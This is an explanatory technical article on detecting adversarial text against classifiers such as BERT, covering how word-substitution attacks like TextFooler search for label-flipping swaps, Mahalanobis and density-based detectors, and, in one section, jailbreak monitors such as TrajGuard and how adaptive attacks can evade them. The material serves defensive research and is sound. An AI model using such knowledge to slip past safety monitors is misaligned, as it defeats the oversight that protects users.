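# Detecting adversarial text: Mahalanobis distance, perturbation discriminators, word frequency and density estimation

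## What an adversarial text is and what a detector must do

An adversarial text is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually by swapping a few words for near-synonyms, so that a text classifier changes its label while the meaning for a human reader stays the same. The classifier under attack, called the victim classifier, might sort reviews into positive and negative, news by topic, or email into spam and legitimate mail. A detector is a separate program that scores each incoming text and flags the ones that are probably adversarial before anyone acts on the victim classifier's label.

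The idea came from image recognition, where tiny changes to pixel values can alter a classifier's output even though the two pictures look identical. Text has no exact counterpart. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sequences of words are never entirely indistinguishable, so any definition of an adversarial text has to specify which differences count as small. Most of the founding work dates from 2018 to 2022. The models attacked are usually BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its close relative RoBERTa, each trained further on a single labelling task.

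### The definition

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a classifier of short film reviews, using this sentence: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack program changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". A reader still finds the review negative, but the classifier's label switched to positive.

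Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, put the definition in symbols. Let F be the victim classifier and F* an oracle that always gives the true label (in practice, a careful human reader). An altered text x_adv is a successful adversarial example of the original x if

F*(x) = F(x) ≠ F(x_adv), and C_i(x, x_adv) = 1 for every constraint i.

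The first condition requires that the classifier labelled the original text correctly and labels the altered text differently. Each C_i is a test that returns 1 when the two texts are indistinguishable in some chosen respect. The formula does not explicitly require x_adv and x to have the same true label, so the constraints have to ensure this. Jin and colleagues therefore list a separate requirement that human readers give both texts the same label.

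Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on adversarial text into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. Garbling many of the characters breaks the limit on how far the spelling may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks the fourth constraint, that a reader should not suspect tampering. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the true label, but not always. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

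### How a word-substitution attack works

A word-substitution attack automatically searches for word replacements that change the label a classifier gives a text. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is the standard pattern. The attacker only needs to be able to submit texts and get back labels with confidence scores, without access to the classifier's internals.

The search begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word w in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the current label falls:

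importance(w) = confidence with w − confidence without w.

If the deletion alone changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the score. It then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would break the grammar.

Next it takes the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements. It keeps those with the same part of speech, tries each one in the sentence, and discards any that lowers the sentence's similarity to the original below a fixed limit. If any remaining candidates change the label, the program picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

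As an invented example, suppose the classifier labels the film review above "negative" with 95% confidence. Removing "contrived" lowers the confidence to 70%, while removing "reality" lowers it only to 93%. Their importance scores are therefore 0.25 and 0.02, so the attack tries to replace "contrived" long before "reality". Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" lowers the confidence to 72%. The label is still "negative", so the attack keeps the swap and continues. Substituting in "circumstances" lowers the confidence to 58%, and then "fully" lowers it to 46%. With two classes, the label changes when confidence falls below 50%, so the search ends.

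Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead and altered the same number, BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking.

### Four attacks

Most detection studies test against some or all of four attacks, which differ mainly in where the replacement words come from and how strictly the program checks them.

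*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built English database. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the true label. It then ranks the words by that reduction multiplied by a weight based on the word's saliency, which is the fall in confidence when an "unknown word" marker replaces it. In a long, enthusiastic film review, replacing only "funny" with "laughable" changed the label from positive, with 96.72% confidence, to negative, with 74.78%. The original method also swaps names of people and places for other names of the same type. TextAttack, the open-source library that Yoo and colleagues used to generate all their attacks, includes only the WordNet swap in its version,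 so benchmark results for PWWS probably concern synonyms alone.

TextFooler finds replacements for a word by looking for words with nearby vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and TextFooler uses vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Each word has the same vector in every context, so a replacement with a nearby vector can still fit a given sentence poorly.

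BAE addresses this weakness. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, blank out the word and let BERT propose fillers that suit the surrounding text. Fluency does not guarantee the right meaning: for "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad". BAE therefore also filters candidates by sentence similarity. The difference in style is easy to see on one sentence. From "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises." BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". Both changed the label to negative. (Garg and Ramakrishnan also describe versions of BAE that insert words as well as replacing them.)

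TextFooler-adjusted, from Morris and colleagues, runs the same search as TextFooler but with tighter limits and a grammar checker. The changes that pass can still be very small. For example, replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's label.

Yoo and colleagues used the following settings in their benchmark. Both limits are cosine similarities, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

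| Attack | Source of replacements | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none |
| TextFooler | nearby word vectors | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| BAE | words proposed by BERT | none | 0.94 |
| TextFooler-adjusted | nearby word vectors | 0.9 | 0.98 |

These settings sometimes differ from those in the original papers. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's word limit, and Garg and Ramakrishnan give 0.8 as BAE's sentence limit. Results for the same attack in two studies may therefore be based on somewhat different texts.

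Human ratings give mixed evidence that altered texts keep their meaning. Jin and colleagues reported that human labels for original and altered film reviews agreed in 92% of cases. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. They suspect that people asked only about similarity will call two sentences similar when a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. TextFooler's output averaged 3.28, below their standard of 4 ("agree"). With the tighter limits, the average rose to about 4 on each of three review datasets, but far fewer attacks succeeded.

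Benchmarks count any text from the attack program as an adversarial example if it changes the classifier's label and stays within the automatic limits, and no one checks each text by hand. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that labels the second version negative is arguably correct. A detector that flags this version has therefore detected a tampered text, but not an adversarial example in the strict sense.

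Character-level attacks misspell words instead of replacing them. TextBugger and DeepWordBug find the critical parts of a text and alter the characters there, while HotFlip uses the classifier's gradients to choose its swaps (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*). The result still looks like the original to a human reader, and spell-checkers are the usual countermeasure.

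### Feature vectors and the decision boundary

Several detectors use the victim classifier's internal representation of the text instead of its words. In BERT-base, the input to the final layer is a feature vector z of 768 numbers that represents the whole text. For each class k, the final layer computes a score w_k · z + b_k, where the weights w_k and the constant b_k are learned in training. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores are equal. With two classes, it is a flat surface that divides the feature space in two.

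For illustration, suppose each review is represented by two numbers instead of 768, and the classifier labels it "positive" whenever the first exceeds the second. Ordinary positive reviews cluster around (4, 1) and ordinary negative ones around (1, 4). A review at (3.8, 1.2) is clearly positive. An attack moves it one swap at a time and stops as soon as the label changes, say at (2.4, 2.5). The classifier now outputs "negative", but the point lies between the two clusters, where few genuine reviews fall.

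*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks often end just past the decision boundary. This is only a tendency, as two published PWWS examples on a four-topic news classifier show. Changing "publishing" to "publication" moved one item from Business to Science/Technology with a confidence of 33.81%, where the minimum for a winning class is 25%. Changing "nuclear" to "atomic" moved another from Science/Technology to World news with a confidence of 86.66%, higher than the confidence in the original label. A single swap can move a text well past the boundary, and a detector that looks for low confidence would probably miss the second item.

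### Detection and correction

Zhu and colleagues define the detector as a function D that takes a text and returns 1 if it is adversarial and 0 if it is clean. Correction goes further and assigns the altered text its right label. A system can do this by restoring the original words or by making the classifier robust enough that the swaps have no effect. Zhang and colleagues argue for detection on practical grounds, since an operator can add a detector to a running system without changing the victim classifier, while robust methods often require new training and may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

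Yoo and colleagues argue for discarding adversarial texts instead of correcting them when the classifier is used to learn about a population, as when a company aggregates reviews. Suppose a film has 1,000 genuine reviews, 600 of them positive, and someone adds 100 adversarial reviews that readers would see as negative but the classifier labels positive. If these go undetected, the positive share rises from 60% to 63.6% (700 of 1,100). A perfect corrector would label all 100 as negative, making the share 54.5% (600 of 1,100), which is further from the true 60% than without correction. Discarding the added reviews restores the true share because they never came from the audience.

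Wrongly discarding genuine reviews also does little harm in this setting if the detector discards the same proportion of positive and negative ones. If it discards a tenth of each, 540 of the remaining 900 are positive, which is still 60%. If all 100 wrongly discarded reviews are negative, the positive share rises to 66.7%, and the detector does more harm than the attacker.

Discarding flagged texts works less well when every text needs an answer, as with customer complaints that a classifier routes by urgency. The operator can instead send flagged texts to a person or to a slower, more robust classifier, and process the rest as usual.

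### Measuring a detector

Most of these detectors reduce a text to a single suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a detection threshold. Suppose 100 adversarial and 100 clean texts give these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 80 | 20 |
| Clean | 10 | 90 |

If a detector flags 80 of 100 adversarial texts and 10 of 100 clean ones, its true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is 80%, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 90, or 88.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 84.2%. Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of adversarial texts in the test set, while TPR and FPR do not.

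Yoo and colleagues, whose benchmark later studies often reuse, describe TPR with the definition of precision, but their reported scores show that they computed recall. One detector in their results has a TPR of 48.7% at an FPR of 10% on a roughly even mix of adversarial and clean texts. Treating 48.7% as recall gives an F1 of 61.4%, the figure they report, whereas treating it as precision would give about 16%.

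Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean texts. AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random adversarial text gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. For example, if adversarial texts score 9, 7 and 4 and clean texts score 6, 3 and 2, the adversarial text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 89%. A detector with a high AUC can still have a low TPR at the threshold an operator would use, so studies also report TPR at a fixed FPR.

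Yoo and colleagues fix the FPR at 10% and note that the right level depends on the stakes. An operator can set the threshold for this rate using only clean texts, by choosing the score that 90% of them fall below. For one version of their detector, Zhang and colleagues instead choose the threshold that gives the best F1, which requires adversarial examples to tune on.

### Four signals

The suspicion score measures different things in different families of detector. TextFooler's "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises" contains signals that each family could use.

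Feature-space methods, which include the Mahalanobis detector and robust density estimation (RDE), measure how far the text's feature vector lies from those of ordinary texts with the same label, without examining the wording. Perturbation discriminators such as DISP test each word against its context, and "citations" is an obvious candidate because it stands where the sentence needs a verb. Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) replaces rare words, perhaps "disparate" or "revel", with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence drops. Perplexity detectors use a language model to compute the probability of the whole sentence, which is very low here. BAE's version of the same sentence, "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", contains no rare words or broken grammar, so a detector that relies on the wording has much less evidence of an attack.

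## Mahalanobis distance: how far a text lies from its class

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the average of a group, scaled by how much the group varies in each direction. A detector can use it to compare the feature vector of an incoming text with those of ordinary training texts, treating a large distance as a sign of tampering. The method came to text from image recognition. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for detecting both adversarial images and images unlike those in the training data.

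### Distance in units of spread

Suppose each text has only two features, and the texts of one class have mean (0, 0), with variance 4 in the first feature and 0.04 in the second. The point (3, 0) is three units from the mean and the point (0, 1) is only one unit away. To get the squared Mahalanobis distance, divide each squared difference by the variance in that direction:

- for (3, 0): 3² / 4 = 2.25
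- for (0, 1): 1² / 0.04 = 25

The point (0, 1) is therefore much further from the mean than (3, 0) by this measure, at 5 standard deviations compared with 1.5, even though it is nearer in ordinary distance. Many ordinary texts differ from the mean by three units on the first feature, but almost none differ by one unit on the second.

Features usually vary together, so the general formula uses the whole covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair:

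d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the feature vector and μ is the class mean. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.05 and 20. The second is much larger because the combination of values is unusual, although each value is normal on its own.

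### From class averages to a suspicion score

Lee and colleagues wanted an alternative to the classifier's confidence, which can be high for inputs unlike any training example. For instance, the invented review classifier from the previous section labels a text "positive" when its first feature exceeds its second. It would assign higher confidence to a text at (12, 1) than to one at (4, 1), the centre of the positive cluster, although no genuine review lies near (12, 1).

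Their method starts from a finished classifier and does not retrain it. It runs the training examples through the classifier, collects their feature vectors and computes the mean μ_c of each class c. It then computes a single covariance matrix for all classes together:

Σ = average over all training examples of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the example's own label.

For a new input, the method computes the squared distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

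M(z) = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Because of the minus sign, a higher M means a more typical text, and a very negative M is suspicious. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions), M equals twice the log of the probability density under the nearest class, plus a constant.

In the invented example, genuine positive reviews cluster around (4, 1) and genuine negative ones around (1, 4). Suppose both features have variance 0.25 within each class and are uncorrelated. The original positive review at (3.8, 1.2) has a squared distance of 0.32 from its class mean. The attack moves it to (2.4, 2.5), where its squared distance is 19.24 from the positive mean and 16.84 from the negative mean, so M falls from −0.32 to −16.84. With two Gaussian features, about one clean text in ten has a squared distance above 4.6, so a detector set to a 10%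 false positive rate would easily flag the altered review.

### Why the classes might be Gaussian

The argument for Gaussian classes comes from Gaussian discriminant analysis, an old method that models each class as a Gaussian and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable one. Let β_c be the share of class c in the data. Bayes' rule gives

P(c | z) = β_c p(z | c) / (sum of the same product over all classes).

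With a shared covariance, p(z | c) is proportional to exp(−½ d_c²(z)), where d_c is the distance to the mean of class c. Multiplying out the squared distance gives three terms:

d_c²(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. What remains is

P(c | z) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / (sum of the same expression over all classes),

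with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. This is exactly the softmax function, with which neural classifiers turn their final scores into probabilities. Gaussian classes with one covariance therefore imply a softmax classifier.

A softmax posterior does not imply that the class densities are Gaussian. Softmax probabilities depend only on the ratios between class densities, so multiplying every density by the same function of z leaves them unchanged. Densities of the form p(z | c) = h(z) exp(w_c · z + a_c) yield a softmax posterior whatever the shape of h, and the Gaussian is only one case.

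Counts provide a simple counterexample. Suppose the only feature is the number of exclamation marks, n, and that it follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts) with mean 2 in one class and 6 in the other. If both classes are equally common, the log-odds in favour of the class with mean 2 are 4 − 1.10n. This is linear in n, so a softmax classifier can fit it exactly. But the classes are not Gaussian, because the counts are skewed whole numbers, and their variances differ (2 and 6).

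Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" follow Gaussian distributions. In support, they assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and this matched the accuracy of the original softmax layer on three image datasets. This is evidence that the class means and the covariance capture what separates the classes. But detection depends on how many genuine examples lie far from every class, and a model can misjudge that even when it classifies accurately.

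Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, object more specifically to the shared covariance. They point out that a softmax classifier compares a feature vector with each class by an inner product, so the label depends largely on the vector's direction. The features of each class therefore stretch outwards from the origin in a different direction, and one shared ellipse describes them badly. Kamoi and Kobayashi found this pattern when they trained a digit classifier with only two final features.

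### The extra steps for images

The full image detector adds three things to the basic score.

Before scoring an image, input pre-processing computes how M responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases M. The aim is to make normal and abnormal images easier to tell apart. Adversarial attacks use the same kind of calculation to mislead a classifier.

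The detector also computes a score M_ℓ at several layers ℓ of the network, each with its own means and covariance. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separated abnormal images better than the final one. The detector combines the scores into a weighted sum. Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, learns the weights from examples of normal and abnormal images, so a layer that does not help gets a weight near zero.

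They measured the separate gains from pre-processing and combining layers on unfamiliar images, not adversarial ones. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the detector had to spot photographs of house numbers. At a false positive rate of 5%, the basic score caught 54.5% of them. Pre-processing alone raised this to 92.3%, combining layers alone to 91.5%, and both to 96.4%.

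Lee and colleagues tested four attacks on images. FGSM takes a single step that increases the classifier's error, and BIM repeats smaller steps of the same kind. DeepFool looks for the nearest image with a different label, and CW optimises a trade-off between the size of the change and the classifier's error. The team fitted the regression on a tenth of the test images, including attacked versions, and evaluated it on the rest.

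They then repeated the test with a regression fitted only on FGSM images, to see whether the detector would catch other attacks. The table gives the AUC in percent for ResNet, a standard image classifier. In each cell, the left figure is for a detector fitted on the attack being tested, and the right figure is for one fitted only on FGSM.

| Images | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.57 / 98.91 | 91.57 / 78.06 | 95.84 / 93.90 |
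| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 96.90 / 96.38 | 85.26 / 81.95 | 91.77 / 90.96 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.15 / 95.39 | 95.73 / 72.20 | 92.15 / 86.73 |

Transfer works well for BIM and fairly well for CW, but it is much less reliable for DeepFool, with a loss of more than 23 points on house numbers. The Mahalanobis detector still beat the strongest earlier method, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), in most comparisons. LID uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data occupy around it. On CW attacks against CIFAR-10, LID reached an AUC of 82.23% when fitted on that attack and 77.53% when fitted on FGSM.

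All these figures include pre-processing and several layers, and all depend on a supply of adversarial examples for the regression.

### The text version: the MLE baseline

Yoo and colleagues adapted the method to text as a point of comparison for their own detector. They call it MLE, after the maximum likelihood estimates of the mean and covariance that it uses. It takes the feature vector from the last attention layer of BERT or RoBERTa, just before the classification layer, and works as follows:

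1. For each class k, compute the mean μ_k and a separate covariance matrix Σ_k from the training texts with that label.
2. Run the new text through the victim classifier to obtain its feature vector z and its predicted label.
3. Compute the Gaussian density of z under the predicted class, and treat a low density as suspicious.

The baseline uses no regression, because Yoo and colleagues assume that the defender has no adversarial examples to train on. It also omits the other layers and the pre-processing, the two steps that added most to detection of unfamiliar images. Pre-processing shifts every input value slightly, which is possible with pixels but not with words, although a program could shift the word vectors inside the model.

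If each class has its own covariance, the term zᵀΣ_k⁻¹z differs between classes and doesn't cancel, so the Gaussian model no longer corresponds to a softmax layer. It may still describe the features better, especially if the classes spread in different directions.

The score also stops being a pure distance. The log of the density is

log p(z | k) = −½ d_k²(z) − ½ log det Σ_k − constant,

where the determinant det Σ_k measures the overall volume of the class. Suppose one class has variances 4 and 0.04, so its determinant is 0.16, while another has variance 1 in both directions and a determinant of 1. At the same Mahalanobis distance, a text in the more compact class gets a log density about 0.92 higher. A single threshold for both classes will then allow texts in the compact class to stray further.

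Measuring the distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one changes the result only when the two classes differ. If an attack changes the label but leaves the feature vector closer to the original class, the distance to the predicted class is larger, so the text looks more suspicious than it would if measured from the nearest class.

Separate covariances also require estimating more parameters. With 768 features, one symmetric matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and a two-class problem needs two matrices, so the estimates can be unstable. The baseline still performs reasonably well on long texts, with an AUC between 92% and 96% on IMDB film reviews against all four standard attacks.

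### Why an attack should increase the distance

The usual explanation is that attacks often stop just past the decision boundary, where training texts are rare, so the density under the predicted class is low. Yoo and colleagues use this to design a stronger attacker, who keeps changing words after the label has switched.

Crossing the boundary adds more distance when the classes are better separated. Let D be the Mahalanobis distance between two class means, and assume a shared covariance and equally common classes. The boundary then passes through the midpoint between the means, at a squared distance of D²/4 from each. In the invented example, D² is 72, so the midpoint has a squared distance of 18, far above that of ordinary reviews.

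With 768 features, however, random variation adds up. If the features were Gaussian, clean texts would have an average squared distance of 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. Under the same model, if a classifier is 99% confident at the centre of a class, the squared distance between the class means (D²) is about 9.2, and the boundary lies at a squared distance of only 2.3 from the centre. An increase of 2.3 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Real classifiers need not obey this model, and their class means may lie much further apart than their confidence implies, but closeness to the boundary alone does not guarantee a useful signal.

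The image results also only partly fit the boundary explanation. DeepFool searches for the nearest point across the boundary, so its images should be easy to detect if closeness to the boundary were the main clue. Lee and colleagues tested two networks on three datasets. When they fitted the regression on the same attack they were testing, DeepFool was the hardest of the four attacks to detect in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. BIM, which keeps taking steps rather than searching for the nearest crossing, was much easier to detect. However, the detector combined several layers, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the final layer.

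Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for the signal in another place. They rotated the feature space into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the training data vary along each, and rewrote the squared distance as a sum:

d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N,

where y_i is the displacement from the mean along direction i and λ_i is the variance in that direction. The first worked example above is such a sum, with λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 0.04. Dividing by a tiny variance turns a small displacement into a large contribution.

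The final layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 features. A classifier that used only the nine directions with the most variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. One that used the other 503 directions reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. But those 503 directions were better at detecting the house-number images, with an AUC of 94.05% compared with 88.09% for the main nine. The full distance reached 93.92%, and ordinary distance, which gives no extra weight to directions of low variance, reached 89.33%.

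(The directions in the two experiments are not quite identical, because the detection test subtracts class means first. A version that uses the same directions as the accuracy test gave almost the same result, 93.94%.)

So most of the signal in that experiment came from directions that the classifier barely uses. FGSM images, like the house numbers, varied more than clean images along these directions. An attack can apparently leave traces in parts of the feature vector that have little to do with the label.

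To test this further, Kamoi and Kobayashi ignored the class labels. Their "marginal" score fits one Gaussian to all the training features and measures the distance from the overall mean. If position near the boundary were the main signal, this score should fail badly. In the invented example, the overall mean is (2.5, 2.5), which is on the boundary. The altered review at (2.4, 2.5) would have a squared distance of about 0.02, while the centre of the negative class would have 0.95, so the attack would look more typical than an ordinary review.

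On adversarial images, the class-free score did almost as well as the original in most cases. With both extra steps, its AUC for CW attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet was 95.8%, against 95.9% for the original. The main exception was DeepFool on CIFAR-100, where its AUC was 73.5%, against 85.3% for the original. When the detector was fitted on the attack being tested, the original score also did at least slightly better against DeepFool and CW in every other combination of network and dataset.

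Position relative to the classes therefore seems to help the detector, but much of the detector's power on images comes from something else. Both explanations could apply to text. Their balance may differ in BERT, because Kamoi and Kobayashi tested image classifiers against pixel attacks, and swapping a word may affect a model differently from slightly changing every pixel.

### Where the distance should fail

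Mahalanobis distance fails most clearly when an adversarial text's features lie deep inside the wrong class. In the invented example, an attack that reached (1.2, 3.8) would have a squared distance of 0.32 from the negative mean, the same as the original review's squared distance from the positive mean. A single swap can sometimes do this by accident, and an attacker can aim for it by continuing to alter the text after it crosses the boundary. Traces in the low-variance directions might still reveal the attack, but the defender cannot rely on them.

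Classes that are not Gaussian cause errors in both directions. Suppose the negative reviews form two groups, one about bad acting and one about bad sound, centred at −3 and 3 on some feature, each with variance 1. The class then has mean 0 and variance 10. A text at 0 falls in the gap where almost no genuine reviews lie, but its squared distance is zero. A typical complaint about sound, at 3, has a squared distance of 0.9, so the detector would rank the text in the gap as more normal.

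Yoo and colleagues found signs of a milder problem in BERT's features for short film reviews. After reducing the features to two dimensions, they saw some reviews far from both classes and many more that lay further out than a Gaussian would predict. An operator who sets the threshold on clean texts can still keep the false positive rate at 10%. But when clean texts are widely scattered, the threshold has to be higher, and more attacks fall below it.

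False alarms on honest but unusual text are the hardest of these failures to avoid, because the method was designed to flag unusual inputs. Lee and colleagues counted it as a success when their method detected images of house numbers given to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. But the distance doesn't indicate why a text is unusual, so a defender who wants to catch only deliberate tampering would get false alarms on reviews written in an unfamiliar dialect or about a new kind of product.

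### Jailbreak prompts and language models

Researchers have since extended Mahalanobis distance from text classifiers to large language models, where they use it to detect jailbreaks. These are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks are not adversarial texts in the strict sense, because they do not change a fixed label and need not be slight alterations of innocent prompts, but the measurement is similar. At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or word fragment) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A detector can measure how far the hidden state lies from a reference group.

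*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still uses the plain outlier test. It fits a mean and covariance to the features of legitimate prompts and flags any prompt whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold. But prompts alone can be a weak basis for detection. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that under attacks adapted to the detector, the single-layer features of jailbreak and benign prompts become effectively inseparable.

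Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, measure the model's reply instead. They found that jailbreak prompts often overlap with benign ones when the reply begins, because the harmful intent is disguised. As the model writes out the harmful content, its hidden states move towards those of openly malicious requests.

TrajGuard builds its reference groups from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. It monitors eight layers, averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and compresses the result to 64 dimensions. At each layer it fits one Gaussian to the benign group and another to the malicious group, adding a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. The risk score is a difference:

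risk = distance to the benign mean − distance to the malicious mean.

A positive score means the reply has moved closer to the malicious group. The score compares the reply with two known groups, whereas the text baseline measures only how unusual an input is. TrajGuard needs no further training of the model, but it needs examples of malicious requests, and it uses a separate set of jailbreaks to help choose its eight layers.

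The program smooths the score over recent tokens and averages it across the layers. When the result exceeds a threshold for three steps in a row, the program pauses the reply and prompts a language model (by default, the one being protected) to classify the text so far as safe or unsafe. The program ends the reply if the text is classified as unsafe; otherwise it resets the score to zero and continues the reply.

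Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The figures below show the average share of attacks that succeeded. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that screens prompts, was the strongest alternative overall.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
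| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues summarise this as an average defence rate of 95%. That figure includes the models' own refusals, since about 35% of the attacks failed without any defence. The results also vary by attack. Prompts written in cipher still succeeded 10% to 19% of the time with TrajGuard in place.

On Vicuna-7B, the complete system did not increase refusals of ordinary instructions, and it raised the refusal rate on harmless questions about sensitive subjects by 1.5 percentage points. It added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 42.8 for Qwen3Guard. When Liu and colleagues used the distance alone, without the second check, the false positive rate on their benign test questions rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system in the same test. The distance is a first filter that takes little compute, and the low false positive rate depends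 on the language model that reviews the texts it flags.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the detector could in theory manipulate the hidden states to avoid detection. They also expect that specialised fields such as medicine or law may need new reference groups, which is another instance of the problem with honest but unusual text. The method reads hidden states while the model is writing, so an outside user of a closed commercial model cannot apply it.

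## Robust density estimation: repairing the Gaussian fit

Robust density estimation (RDE) is a version of the Mahalanobis detector that compresses the feature vectors and removes outliers before fitting a Gaussian to each class. Yoo and colleagues designed it in 2022 to fix two faults in the ordinary fit, which they use as their MLE baseline. The ordinary fit's covariance matrices have almost no variance in some directions, which makes distances unstable, and unusual training texts pull its estimates away from the bulk of the class. Like the baseline, RDE needs no adversarial examples.

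### Directions with almost no variance

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its perpendicular directions. Yoo and colleagues examined 20 matrices, one for each class in four datasets, for both BERT and RoBERTa. The smallest eigenvalues were around 10⁻¹².

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances. Suppose the estimated mean is wrong by only 10⁻³ along a direction with variance 10⁻¹². The error adds

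(10⁻³)² / 10⁻¹² = 10⁶

to the squared distance. The average for a clean text is only 768 if the features are Gaussian.

The wrong mean adds about a million to each text's score, but the exact amount varies, so the operator can't correct the error by moving the threshold. In this direction, an ordinary text lies about one standard deviation, or 10⁻⁶, to either side of the true mean. A text on the side farther from the wrong mean scores 1,002,001, and one on the nearer side scores 998,001. The two texts are equally ordinary, but their scores differ by 4,000, about five times the average distance of a clean text.

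Yoo and colleagues also derive a general limit. Let Δ = z − μ be the displacement from the mean and g(Δ) the squared distance. The condition number κ is the relative change in g for a small relative change in Δ, and it satisfies

κ = ‖Δ‖ · ‖2Σ⁻¹Δ‖ / g(Δ) ≤ C_Δ / λ_min,

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue and C_Δ = 2‖Δ‖² / g(Δ) is a constant for a given text. They put the worst case for an error of 10⁻³ at a scale of 10⁹, which is 10⁻³ multiplied by 10¹². This is a ceiling, and the direct calculation above gives a million.

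Sampling error alone is unlikely to shift the estimated mean by even 10⁻³ along the thin direction. That figure comes from a simulated 768-dimensional Gaussian, where the relative error of the mean was still of that order after 16,384 draws. But the error of a mean shrinks with the spread of the data. With a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 texts, the expected error along the thin direction is about 10⁻⁸, which adds only 0.0001 to the squared distance. Rounding errors and small, harmless differences between the training texts and later ones are more plausible sources of trouble. Any text that differs from the mean by 10⁻³ along such a direction, for whatever reason, has about a million added to its squared distance.

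### Kernel PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, keeps the first few and discards the rest. It would be enough to remove the thinnest directions. Yoo and colleagues chose kernel PCA instead, because it can also pick up curved patterns. It starts from a similarity between pairs of feature vectors, here the radial (or Gaussian) kernel:

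k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²).

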